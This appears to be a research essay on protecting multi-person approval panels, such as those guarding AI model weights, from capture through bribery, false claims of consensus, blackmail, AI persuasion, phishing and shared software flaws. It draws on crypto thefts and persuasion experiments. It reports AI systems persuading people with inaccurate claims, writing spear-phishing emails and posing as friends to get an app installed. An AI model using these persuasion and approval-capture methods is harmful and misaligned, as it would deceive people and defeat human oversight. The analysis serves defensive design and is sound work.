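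For a three-of-five panel, the attacker pays $500, or $400 if one member is left out. But the promise is credible only if the attacker could pay $3 million, because if exactly three members approve, all three votes are pivotal. The plan in the previous section costs more but never requires more than about $1.04 million, if the largest possible loss is $1 million.

The scheme works only if the attacker can see how each member voted and the members trust the attacker's promises. Dal Bó suggests that a large corporation could earn that trust by dealing with one legislature after another. An attacker who plans to steal a model's weights once and disappear can't earn trust that way, and an approver can't enforce the promise of a bribe in court.

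### What stops cheap capture

Unanimity defeats these offers too, because every approval is pivotal when the request passes. Secret voting also defeats them, because an attacker who can't see individual votes can pay only for the result. Dal Bó calculates that the attacker must then fully compensate a majority, which means three people on a panel of five.

The company has to hide the vote count as well as the names, because a published result of 5–0 reveals every vote. It also has to hide both from any AI system it doesn't trust, since a system that maintains the approval log would be well placed to spy for an attacker. Dal Bó notes that secret voting loses its advantage over public voting if the outsider has a spy.

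The offers also become expensive if members care about their own act as well as the outcome. Let L be a member's loss if the request passes, and S the personal cost of having approved it, such as guilt or the risk of prosecution, whatever the result. The attacker can pay S to all n members and promise L to any who turn out to be pivotal, or it can fully compensate just k of them. It chooses whichever is cheaper, so the price is the smaller of

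nS and k(L + S)

On a three-of-five panel, this is only 0.5L if S is a tenth of L, but 5L if the two are equal. Once S reaches 1.5L, the attacker gets no discount. An employee who helps steal a model's weights risks prison, while the harm to the world may feel remote, so S could easily be larger than L for our approvers. This makes almost-free capture much less plausible for them than for a committee whose members have no personal stake in how they vote.

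Public voting tends to raise S, but it also lets the attacker see which members voted as asked. Dal Bó recommends secret voting unless personal accountability is strong and those who judge the votes are well informed. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2019) similarly conclude in *Social pressure, transparency, and voting in committees* that public voting suits committees whose members fear blame too little, and secret voting suits those whose members fear it too much. A company can get much of the benefit of both by hiding votes from everyone except a small audit team that examines them after the decision.

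Dal Bó also considers letting members hold a secret vote, before they decide, on whether to require unanimity. If any one of five approvers can impose the requirement, the attacker must pay all five. If imposing it takes all five votes, the attacker can block it by paying just one. The first version is much safer, but it gives every approver a veto.

### Is a unanimous vote suspicious?

If cheap offers persuade everyone, the vote is unanimous, which might itself be a warning of capture. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan defends a rule of the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases in Talmudic law, under which a unanimous vote to convict acquitted the accused. In Dewan's model, a captured court always convicts unanimously, whatever the facts, so a single dissent shows that the court was not captured.

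The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose uncaptured approvers approve 5% of unsafe requests and reject 5% of safe ones, and a captured panel always votes 5–0 to approve. If the chance that a panel is captured is above about one in 8,900, a 4–1 vote to approve is better evidence that a request is safe than a 5–0 vote.

A company can't reject every unanimous approval, since 77% of legitimate requests would get one. It could audit some unanimous approvals before acting on them. But an attacker using Dal Bó's offers can avoid suspicion by approaching only four members. The fifth sincerely votes no, the request passes 4–1, and there is still no single member whose vote would change the outcome. Dewan assumes that faking a dissent is expensive, which isn't true here.

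### Does random selection make bribery harder?

*How Hard is Bribery in Elections with Randomly Selected Voters* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who bribes voters before a lottery decides whose votes count. Each voter has a price and the same independent chance of selection. The attacker has a fixed budget and tries to maximize its candidate's chance of winning.

With many candidates and some voting rules, such as those in which each voter approves three or more candidates, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a plan whose chance of winning is within a constant factor of the best possible, unless P = NP. The proof uses the case in which every voter is certain, or almost certain, to be selected. The problem was already known to be hard in that case, so the lottery doesn't cause the difficulty.

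If each voter picks one candidate and all bribes cost the same, the attacker's best plan is to ignore the lottery and keep bribing a supporter of whichever rival is ahead until the money runs out. When prices differ, an efficient algorithm can find a plan as close to the best as the attacker likes. With a fixed number of options, such as approve and refuse, the attacker can find the best plan efficiently under any of the scoring rules Tao and colleagues study. They conclude that random selection schemes "do not help much when there are few candidates".

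This is consistent with the earlier finding that random drawing greatly reduces the risk. An attacker with ten attempts can easily work out the best plan, which is to approach any ten people, but that plan has only a 0.019% chance of success.

Conditional offers weaken the draw in a different way. An attacker can promise a bribe to all 100 people in the pool but pay only those who serve and approve, so it wastes no money on the other 95. It still has to approach all 100, though, and if each person has a 10% chance of reporting the offer, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.003%. The draw therefore still protects the panel by exposing the attacker.

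Some voting schemes use decoy ballots, which look real to a buyer but don't count, to waste an attacker's money. *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots* (Parkes, Tylkin and Xia, 2017) shows that a small number of well-distributed decoys can greatly reduce the power of vote buying. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2017) describes a way around them called the Devil's Menu.

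Imagine two groups of 50 people, each with five real ballots and 45 decoys. People know which kind they hold, and nobody sells a real ballot for less than V. The attacker will buy ballots at a good price from only one group, and everyone chooses one of two options:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker chooses the seller's group | Just over V | Just over V/2 |
| Attacker chooses the other group | Almost nothing | Slightly more than almost nothing |

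The attacker chooses the group with fewer applicants for option 1. Option 1 pays more, but a decoy holder who applies for it makes their own group lose. Decoy holders therefore take option 2 and real voters take option 1, which reveals who has the real ballots. The attacker pays about 27.5V, compared with 50V for buying every ballot in one group at the full price. More elaborate menus reduce the price of decoys to almost nothing, and the total to about 5V.

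The attacker has to explain these rules and convince everyone that it will follow them. That might be possible in an anonymous online election, but in a company with 100 vetted approvers, somebody would almost certainly report it.

### "The others have already agreed"

An attacker can also lie about the other votes. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier draft of their paper, describes how the union leader Jimmy Hoffa escaped conviction in 1962 by tampering with the jury. According to a former associate's testimony, Hoffa's middlemen approached as many jurors as possible and seemed to want them to believe that the jury was already bought. One juror was satisfied with a promise that Hoffa would support his promotion. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that real people may believe a claim that the model's fully rational members would reject.

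Such a lie works partly by making an approver feel less responsible for the result. On a three-of-five panel, an approver who thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of approving expects their own vote to decide the result 37.5% of the time. This falls to 4.9% if they think the chance is either 90% or 10%, so the attacker could instead tell each approver privately that the request is bound to fail and they might as well take the money. For an attacker who has plenty of money but can approach few people, the main benefit is a higher success rate. If p rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of capturing a known panel rises from 16.3% to 50%.

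The claim that others have agreed can also mislead an approver who would never take a bribe, because it looks like evidence. Suppose an approver thinks a request is 90% likely to be harmful, then hears that two colleagues have independently approved it. If each colleague is wrong 5% of the time, the approver should lower that estimate to about 2%. The vote-buying models don't include this effect because their members already know that the proposal is bad for them.

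Threats fit the models better. Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out that an attacker can replace the bribes with punishments for those who refuse. The attacker needs enough resources to make the threat believable, but doesn't have to punish anyone if everyone gives in. A blackmailer with material on all five approvers could therefore capture the panel without spending anything more.

Independent, simultaneous and secret voting solves only part of this problem. Secrecy stops the attacker from checking who voted as asked, and simultaneous voting leaves it with no real early approvals to show. But the attacker can still invent early approvals, and approvers who can't see one another's votes can't check whether they are real. The company should tell approvers that nobody should be able to know how the others voted before the decision, so anyone who claims to know is either lying or has found a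 leak. Approvers should report the claim either way.

If approvers voted in turn, they could check such claims, and in the bribery model this raises the price of a three-of-five panel from 1.04 to 1.67. But one deceived approver's real vote could then mislead the next approver, so simultaneous voting still seems better against an attacker who relies on deception.

It also helps to pause a request after a single refusal until the panel has discussed it, as suggested earlier. An approver who believes the other four have agreed then knows that refusing will still make a difference. The pause doesn't help against the opposite lie, that a colleague has already refused, because an approver who believes it sees no harm in approving. To counter that, the company can investigate everyone who approves a harmful request, even if the request fails, so that approving carries a personal risk whatever the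 others do.

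## What do real attacks and persuasion experiments say about the numbers?

The running example assumes that an attacker makes ten serious attempts a year, each with a 30% chance of success, and many of the calculations assume that grooming takes six months on average. The figure of ten attempts is still a guess. Recent thefts from cryptocurrency platforms suggest that six months is realistic for one kind of attack and far too long for others. In experiments with AI-written phishing and AI companions, success rates ranged from about 4% to 54%, but no participant had to authorise anything forbidden.

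### Drift: six months of contact, then three days

Drift Protocol is a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. A five-member Security Council controlled its settings, and any two members could approve a change, which took effect immediately. On 1 April 2026, thieves used two members' approvals to take over the platform. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, reports that they removed about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. *Op risk data*, a summary of losses at financial firms, puts the figure at $295.7 million, about half of Drift's assets.

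The thieves had started much earlier. Devitt (2026), in *‘Six Months in the Making’*, quotes Drift's account, in which a group approached Drift contributors at a large conference in autumn 2025 and posed as a trading firm that wanted to use the platform. BlockEden.xyz's *When Hackers Become Coworkers* (2026) adds that the impostors joined several working sessions and were meeting the team in person by February and March. Drift attributes the operation, with "medium-high confidence", to a North Korean group.

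By 23 March, two council members had signed transactions that would help the thieves take control. BlockSec blames phishing or misleading signing requests and says nobody stole the signers' keys, so the signers were deceived, not bribed. The panel had k = 2 and n = 5. If the friendships led to the signatures, G was about six months. That link is plausible, but BlockSec's analysis, published two days after the theft, doesn't confirm or rule it out.

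On 27 March, Drift changed a council member as planned, which cancelled the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March the attacker had two valid approvals again. If one of five members is replaced at random, both captured members remain 60% of the time, so the attacker may only have needed new signatures from the same people. BlockSec suggests that signers are more likely to approve unfamiliar administrative requests while the membership is changing.

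An attacker whom the whole team already trusts has a large head start with any approver drawn from that team. This is a problem for the rotation models, which mostly restart grooming from zero with each new approver. Rotation would have interrupted the attack on Drift more effectively if Drift had replaced most of the council with people the impostors had never met.

Drift's low threshold also made the attack much easier. If each of five approvers gives in with probability 0.3, the attacker has a 47% chance of capturing at least two, but only a 16% chance of capturing at least three. For an even chance of success, the attacker needs each approver to give in with probability 0.31 if the threshold is two, compared with 0.5 if it is three.

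The attacker also didn't need to deceive both signers at the same time. Approvals on Solana normally expire quickly, but the attacker used a feature that keeps them valid indefinitely. Suppose each of five approvers has a 2% chance of falling for a false request on any given day. Within a month, the attacker has an 11% chance of holding two valid approvals at once if approvals expire at the end of each day, and a 75% chance if they never expire. A company should therefore make approvals expire, especially if it relies on approvers to notice their mistakes.

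### Chainflip: 100 key shares in under 20 hours

Chainflip is a service for swapping cryptocurrencies between blockchains. According to Molly White, who keeps a public record of cryptocurrency losses, 150 computers called validators each hold a share of the signing key. Signing a transaction takes 100 validators, and the system replaces the key every three days.

An attacker registered as a new Chainflip validator at 11:00 UTC on 20 November 2026 and first stole funds at 06:41 the next morning. Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the total loss at about $12.6 million, almost everything in the two vaults. The company's investigation indicates that the attacker exploited a flaw in networking software that the validators shared, ran code on their machines and copied their key shares. Chainflip hasn't yet confirmed every step.

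If the attacker had captured each validator independently with probability 0.3, the chance of capturing at least 100 of 150 would have been less than one in a billion billion. Even with probability 0.5, it would have been about one in 37,000. The attack could succeed anyway because a shared flaw can expose many validators at once. Replacing the keys every few hours might not have helped, because the attacker could have used the same flaw to copy the new ones.

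The procedure for admitting new members also gave the attacker a way in. The attacker's account never became an active validator, but the existing validators accepted connections from it because they must communicate with candidates before admitting them. THORChain, another service for swapping cryptocurrencies, had a similar problem in May 2026. An operator who had joined two days earlier, when the network rotated its members, exploited a flaw in the signing method and took about $10.7 million from one vault. THORChain requires about two thirds of a committee to sign, such as 12 of 18, so a single malicious member should not have been able to take the funds.

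| Theft | Approvals needed | Time to capture | Rotation | Independent captures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 2 of 5 | About six months, then at most three days | One council member changed five days before the theft | Unclear, but similar false requests may have fooled both signers |
| Chainflip | 100 of 150 | Under 20 hours | Keys replaced every three days | No, shared software flaw |
| THORChain | About two thirds | Two days after joining | Attacker joined during a rotation | No, flaw in the signing method |

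A shared flaw can deceive people as well as expose computers. In the February 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, several signers saw the same false display of what they were approving, so their captures were far from independent. BlockEden.xyz puts the loss at $1.5 billion and links the theft to the group it considers most likely to have attacked Drift.

In the Chainflip theft, an automated warning appeared eight minutes after the first theft, but the company hadn't connected the monitor to the system that alerts staff because it had produced false alarms before. The attacker emptied the second vault 22 minutes later, taking about $4 million in dollar-pegged coins as well as other funds. When Chainflip finally decided to replace the keys, it took less than 12 minutes. A quick response to the first warning might have saved the second vault, unless the attacker could have copied the new keys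 too.

### What successful thefts leave out

These thefts provide little evidence about how well random drawing works, because none of the thieves faced a secret panel drawn by lot from a large pool. Drift's attacker could watch changes to the council on a public blockchain, and the panels at Chainflip and THORChain were computers running the same software.

We also can't estimate the success rate p from these attacks, because failed attempts rarely become public. The attackers who deceived two of Drift's signers may have tried the same approach on only those two, or on 200 people at Drift and elsewhere.

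A list of successful thefts also makes common causes look more frequent than they are. In the earlier example, a common cause with a 1% chance of occurring accounts for more than half of the 1.85% risk to a three-of-five panel, and for about 98% of the risk to the secret panel in the running example. So we would expect most successful attacks on well-designed panels to involve a common cause even if such causes were rare. Still, the thefts show that the chance of a common cause isn't negligible, and that an attacker can sometimes exploit one within a day.

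### AI against expert human persuaders

To estimate the success rate, we need experiments that count failures too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject.

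| Persuader | Average shift towards the position (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The coached debaters also practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

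The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

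A company could use the same restriction as a defence. It could limit the length of each request, slow down any exchange between the requester and the approvers, and have someone check the claims first. This wouldn't stop persuasion, but it might remove most of an AI's advantage over a skilled human.

In the experiments, the human persuaders within each group differed little in skill, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If recruiters are this similar, using the same one for every approver adds little correlation between captures. An earlier calculation made this look dangerous because it assumed that one recruiter in ten was brilliant and the rest were poor. Showing every approver the same false document could still make captures much more correlated.

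In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations. Approvers can only say yes or no, so the better comparison for them is the share of people who gave anything, which was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

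### Eight weeks of hints or one open conversation

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion by an AI. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

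Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies haven't appeared in the real world.

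This is less reassuring about approvers, because their job includes reading the case for a request. An attacker who can submit requests can openly try to persuade them each time. The covert result is more relevant to an AI assistant that approvers use for other work. If the assistant slips in occasional arguments for a more relaxed approval policy, the experiment suggests it will change few minds. The experiment didn't test misleading summaries of the requests themselves.

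### Why a change of opinion isn't a capture

An approver whose willingness to authorise a theft rises from 5 to 19 out of 100 will still refuse, so an average shift of 14 points on an opinion scale doesn't mean that 14% of approvers would authorise one.

The effect of persuasion depends heavily on how many approvers would say yes without it. Suppose willingness to approve a forbidden request follows a bell curve. If 1% of approvers would say yes without persuasion, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations, as in the open conversation, raises the share to about 2.5%. If half would, the same shift raises the share to 64%. Political experiments usually involve people near the middle of the curve, whereas a company chooses and trains its approvers to be at the unwilling end.

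However, a panel magnifies small changes in p, the chance of capturing a single approver, when p is low. When p rises from 1% to 2.5%, the chance of capturing three of five approvers rises about 15-fold, from 0.001% to 0.014%. That chance is still small, but a company that tested approvers one at a time could easily miss the increase.

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. This is the study's closest measure to a capture rate. If these were success rates against approvers, an AI would capture a known three-of-five panel 46% of the time and human persuaders 9–22%. But some of these people may have been close to neutral at the start, and they risked nothing by changing their answer, while an approver would risk a job and perhaps prison.

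Opinions also predict behaviour poorly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on political behaviour, not just on survey answers. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier work, effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, and that packing a conversation with information was less effective at moving people to act. We therefore can't multiply a shift in opinion by a fixed factor to get p.

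The experiments could also understate the danger. A real attacker can spend months on one person, offer money, make threats or impersonate a manager. If it can make a request to steal a model's weights look like a routine backup, it doesn't have to convince an approver that the theft is acceptable. Drift's signers, for example, apparently never agreed to hand over the platform.

### Phishing emails and a week of friendship

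Deception experiments resemble capture more closely because they measure what people do. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 people at a university. For some emails, an AI searched the web for the recipient's address, wrote a short profile of the recipient and composed a message to match. Recipients clicked on 3.9% of generic emails, 10.0% of those personalised by AI and 24.2% of those personalised by humans.

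*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher click rates among 101 participants. The rate was 12% for control emails and 54% both for emails from human experts and for those from a fully automated AI system. With about 25 people in each of the four groups, the true rate for AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 73%. The two studies also differ on whether AI can match a human phisher. Czybik and colleagues ran only openly available models on their own computers and limited each search to five pages, so they describe their result as a conservative lower bound.

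Clicking a link is still a much smaller step than giving an approval. In the university phishing data discussed earlier, four times as many people clicked as submitted a password. Defenders can also use AI to screen emails. One model that Heiding and colleagues tested on 381 emails was 97% accurate, with no false alarms.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied slower persuasion, modelled on romance scams. They asked 22 volunteers to text with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' manuals, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

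These percentages correspond to ten and four people. With so few participants, the AI's true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%, which would give it between a 13% and a 76% chance of capturing three of five approvers. Another ten people dropped out. If we count them as failures, the AI's rate falls to 31%. Its closeness to the running example's 0.3 is a coincidence, because installing a puzzle or productivity app for a friend isn't much like releasing a model's weights.

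The next table shows what each measured rate would mean for a known three-of-five panel if the same rate applied to approvers independently.

| What participants did | Study | Rate | Chance that at least three of five would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked in a generic email | Czybik and colleagues | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| Clicked in an AI-personalised email | Czybik and colleagues | 10.0% | 0.86% |
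| Installed an app for a human partner | Gressel and colleagues | 18% | 4.4% |
| Clicked in a human-personalised email | Czybik and colleagues | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Installed an app for an AI partner | Gressel and colleagues | 46% | 43% |
| Clicked in an AI-written email | Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 57% |

The results differ by a factor of about 1,000, even though all these tasks are easier than getting a vetted employee to approve something harmful. So the running example's 16.3% is only one value in a very wide range.

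Real scammers also choose their targets more carefully than the experimenters did. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. These workers described questioning new contacts about their finances and dropping anyone who seemed sceptical or slow to reply. An attacker facing a randomly drawn panel can't select targets this way, because it must persuade three of the five people drawn. Even a reliable success rate from real scams would therefore probably overstate how often an attacker could persuade an approver.

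### How long does persuasion last?

An attacker who captures people in the pool and waits for a lucky draw needs them to stay captured until then. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with an older model, found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month.

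If captured approvers recovered at the rate implied by the fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over ten months, the recovery rate ρ would be about 2.3 a year. An attacker who captures three people a year would have only 1.3 captured people at a time on average, and would have three or more only about 14% of the time. Waiting for the lottery to put three of them on the same panel would almost never work.

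This applies to persuasion, not blackmail. Someone who has already done the attacker a small illegal favour may become easier to control over time. Drift's attacker avoided the problem by collecting signatures that stayed valid even if the signers later changed their minds.

### Plausible ranges

The grooming time G varies so much with the method that a single average is misleading. The thieves who stole from Drift apparently needed about six months, and Gressel and colleagues report that real romance scams build trust over weeks or months. But the AI partner in their experiment obtained a small favour after seven days, and Chainflip's attacker needed less than a day. With grooming in three stages, a ten-week term keeps the risk to a panel below 1% if G averages six months. If an AI could do the same work in a week, the term would have to be under three days to keep the risk that low, and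 the company would have to redraw its panel more than 100 times a year.

The budget B is just as uncertain. Czybik and colleagues estimate that AI personalisation costs about $0.03 per email, so an attacker could personalise emails to all 100 people in the pool for about $3. Scam workers already manage dozens of conversations at once, but none of these studies measured how many people a careful attacker can approach before someone reports the attempt.

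Success rates between 5% and 50% seem possible for a serious attempt on an approver. Across that range, the chance of capturing a known three-of-five panel runs from 0.1% to 50%. If the panel is instead drawn secretly from 100 people, an attacker with ten attempts has at most a 0.09% chance, even at the top of the range, unless it finds a common cause that compromises several approvers at once. A company that can't measure its approvers' resistance to persuasion should therefore rely more on a secret draw than on that resistance.

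The ranges below are for an attacker who wants approval for a harmful action from a pool of 100.

| Method | Success rate p | Grooming time G | People approached per year B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written phishing | 1–10% (guess; measured click rates are 10–54%) | Minutes to days (guess) | Up to 100 (guess; the measured cost is about $3) |
| Deception tailored by a skilled human | 5–50% (guess; measured click rates are 24–54%) | Hours to weeks (guess) | 10–100 (guess) |
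| AI friendship by text | 1–30% (guess; 46% installed a harmless app) | One week for a small favour (measured), weeks to months for a serious one (guess) | 10–100 (guess) |
| Patient recruitment in person | 5–50% (guess) | 3–12 months (guess, based on about six months at Drift) | 5–20 (guess) |
| Flaw in shared software or displays | 0.1–5% a year for the whole panel (guess) | Under 20 hours at Chainflip, two days at THORChain, longer if we count preparation (guess) | No individual approaches needed |
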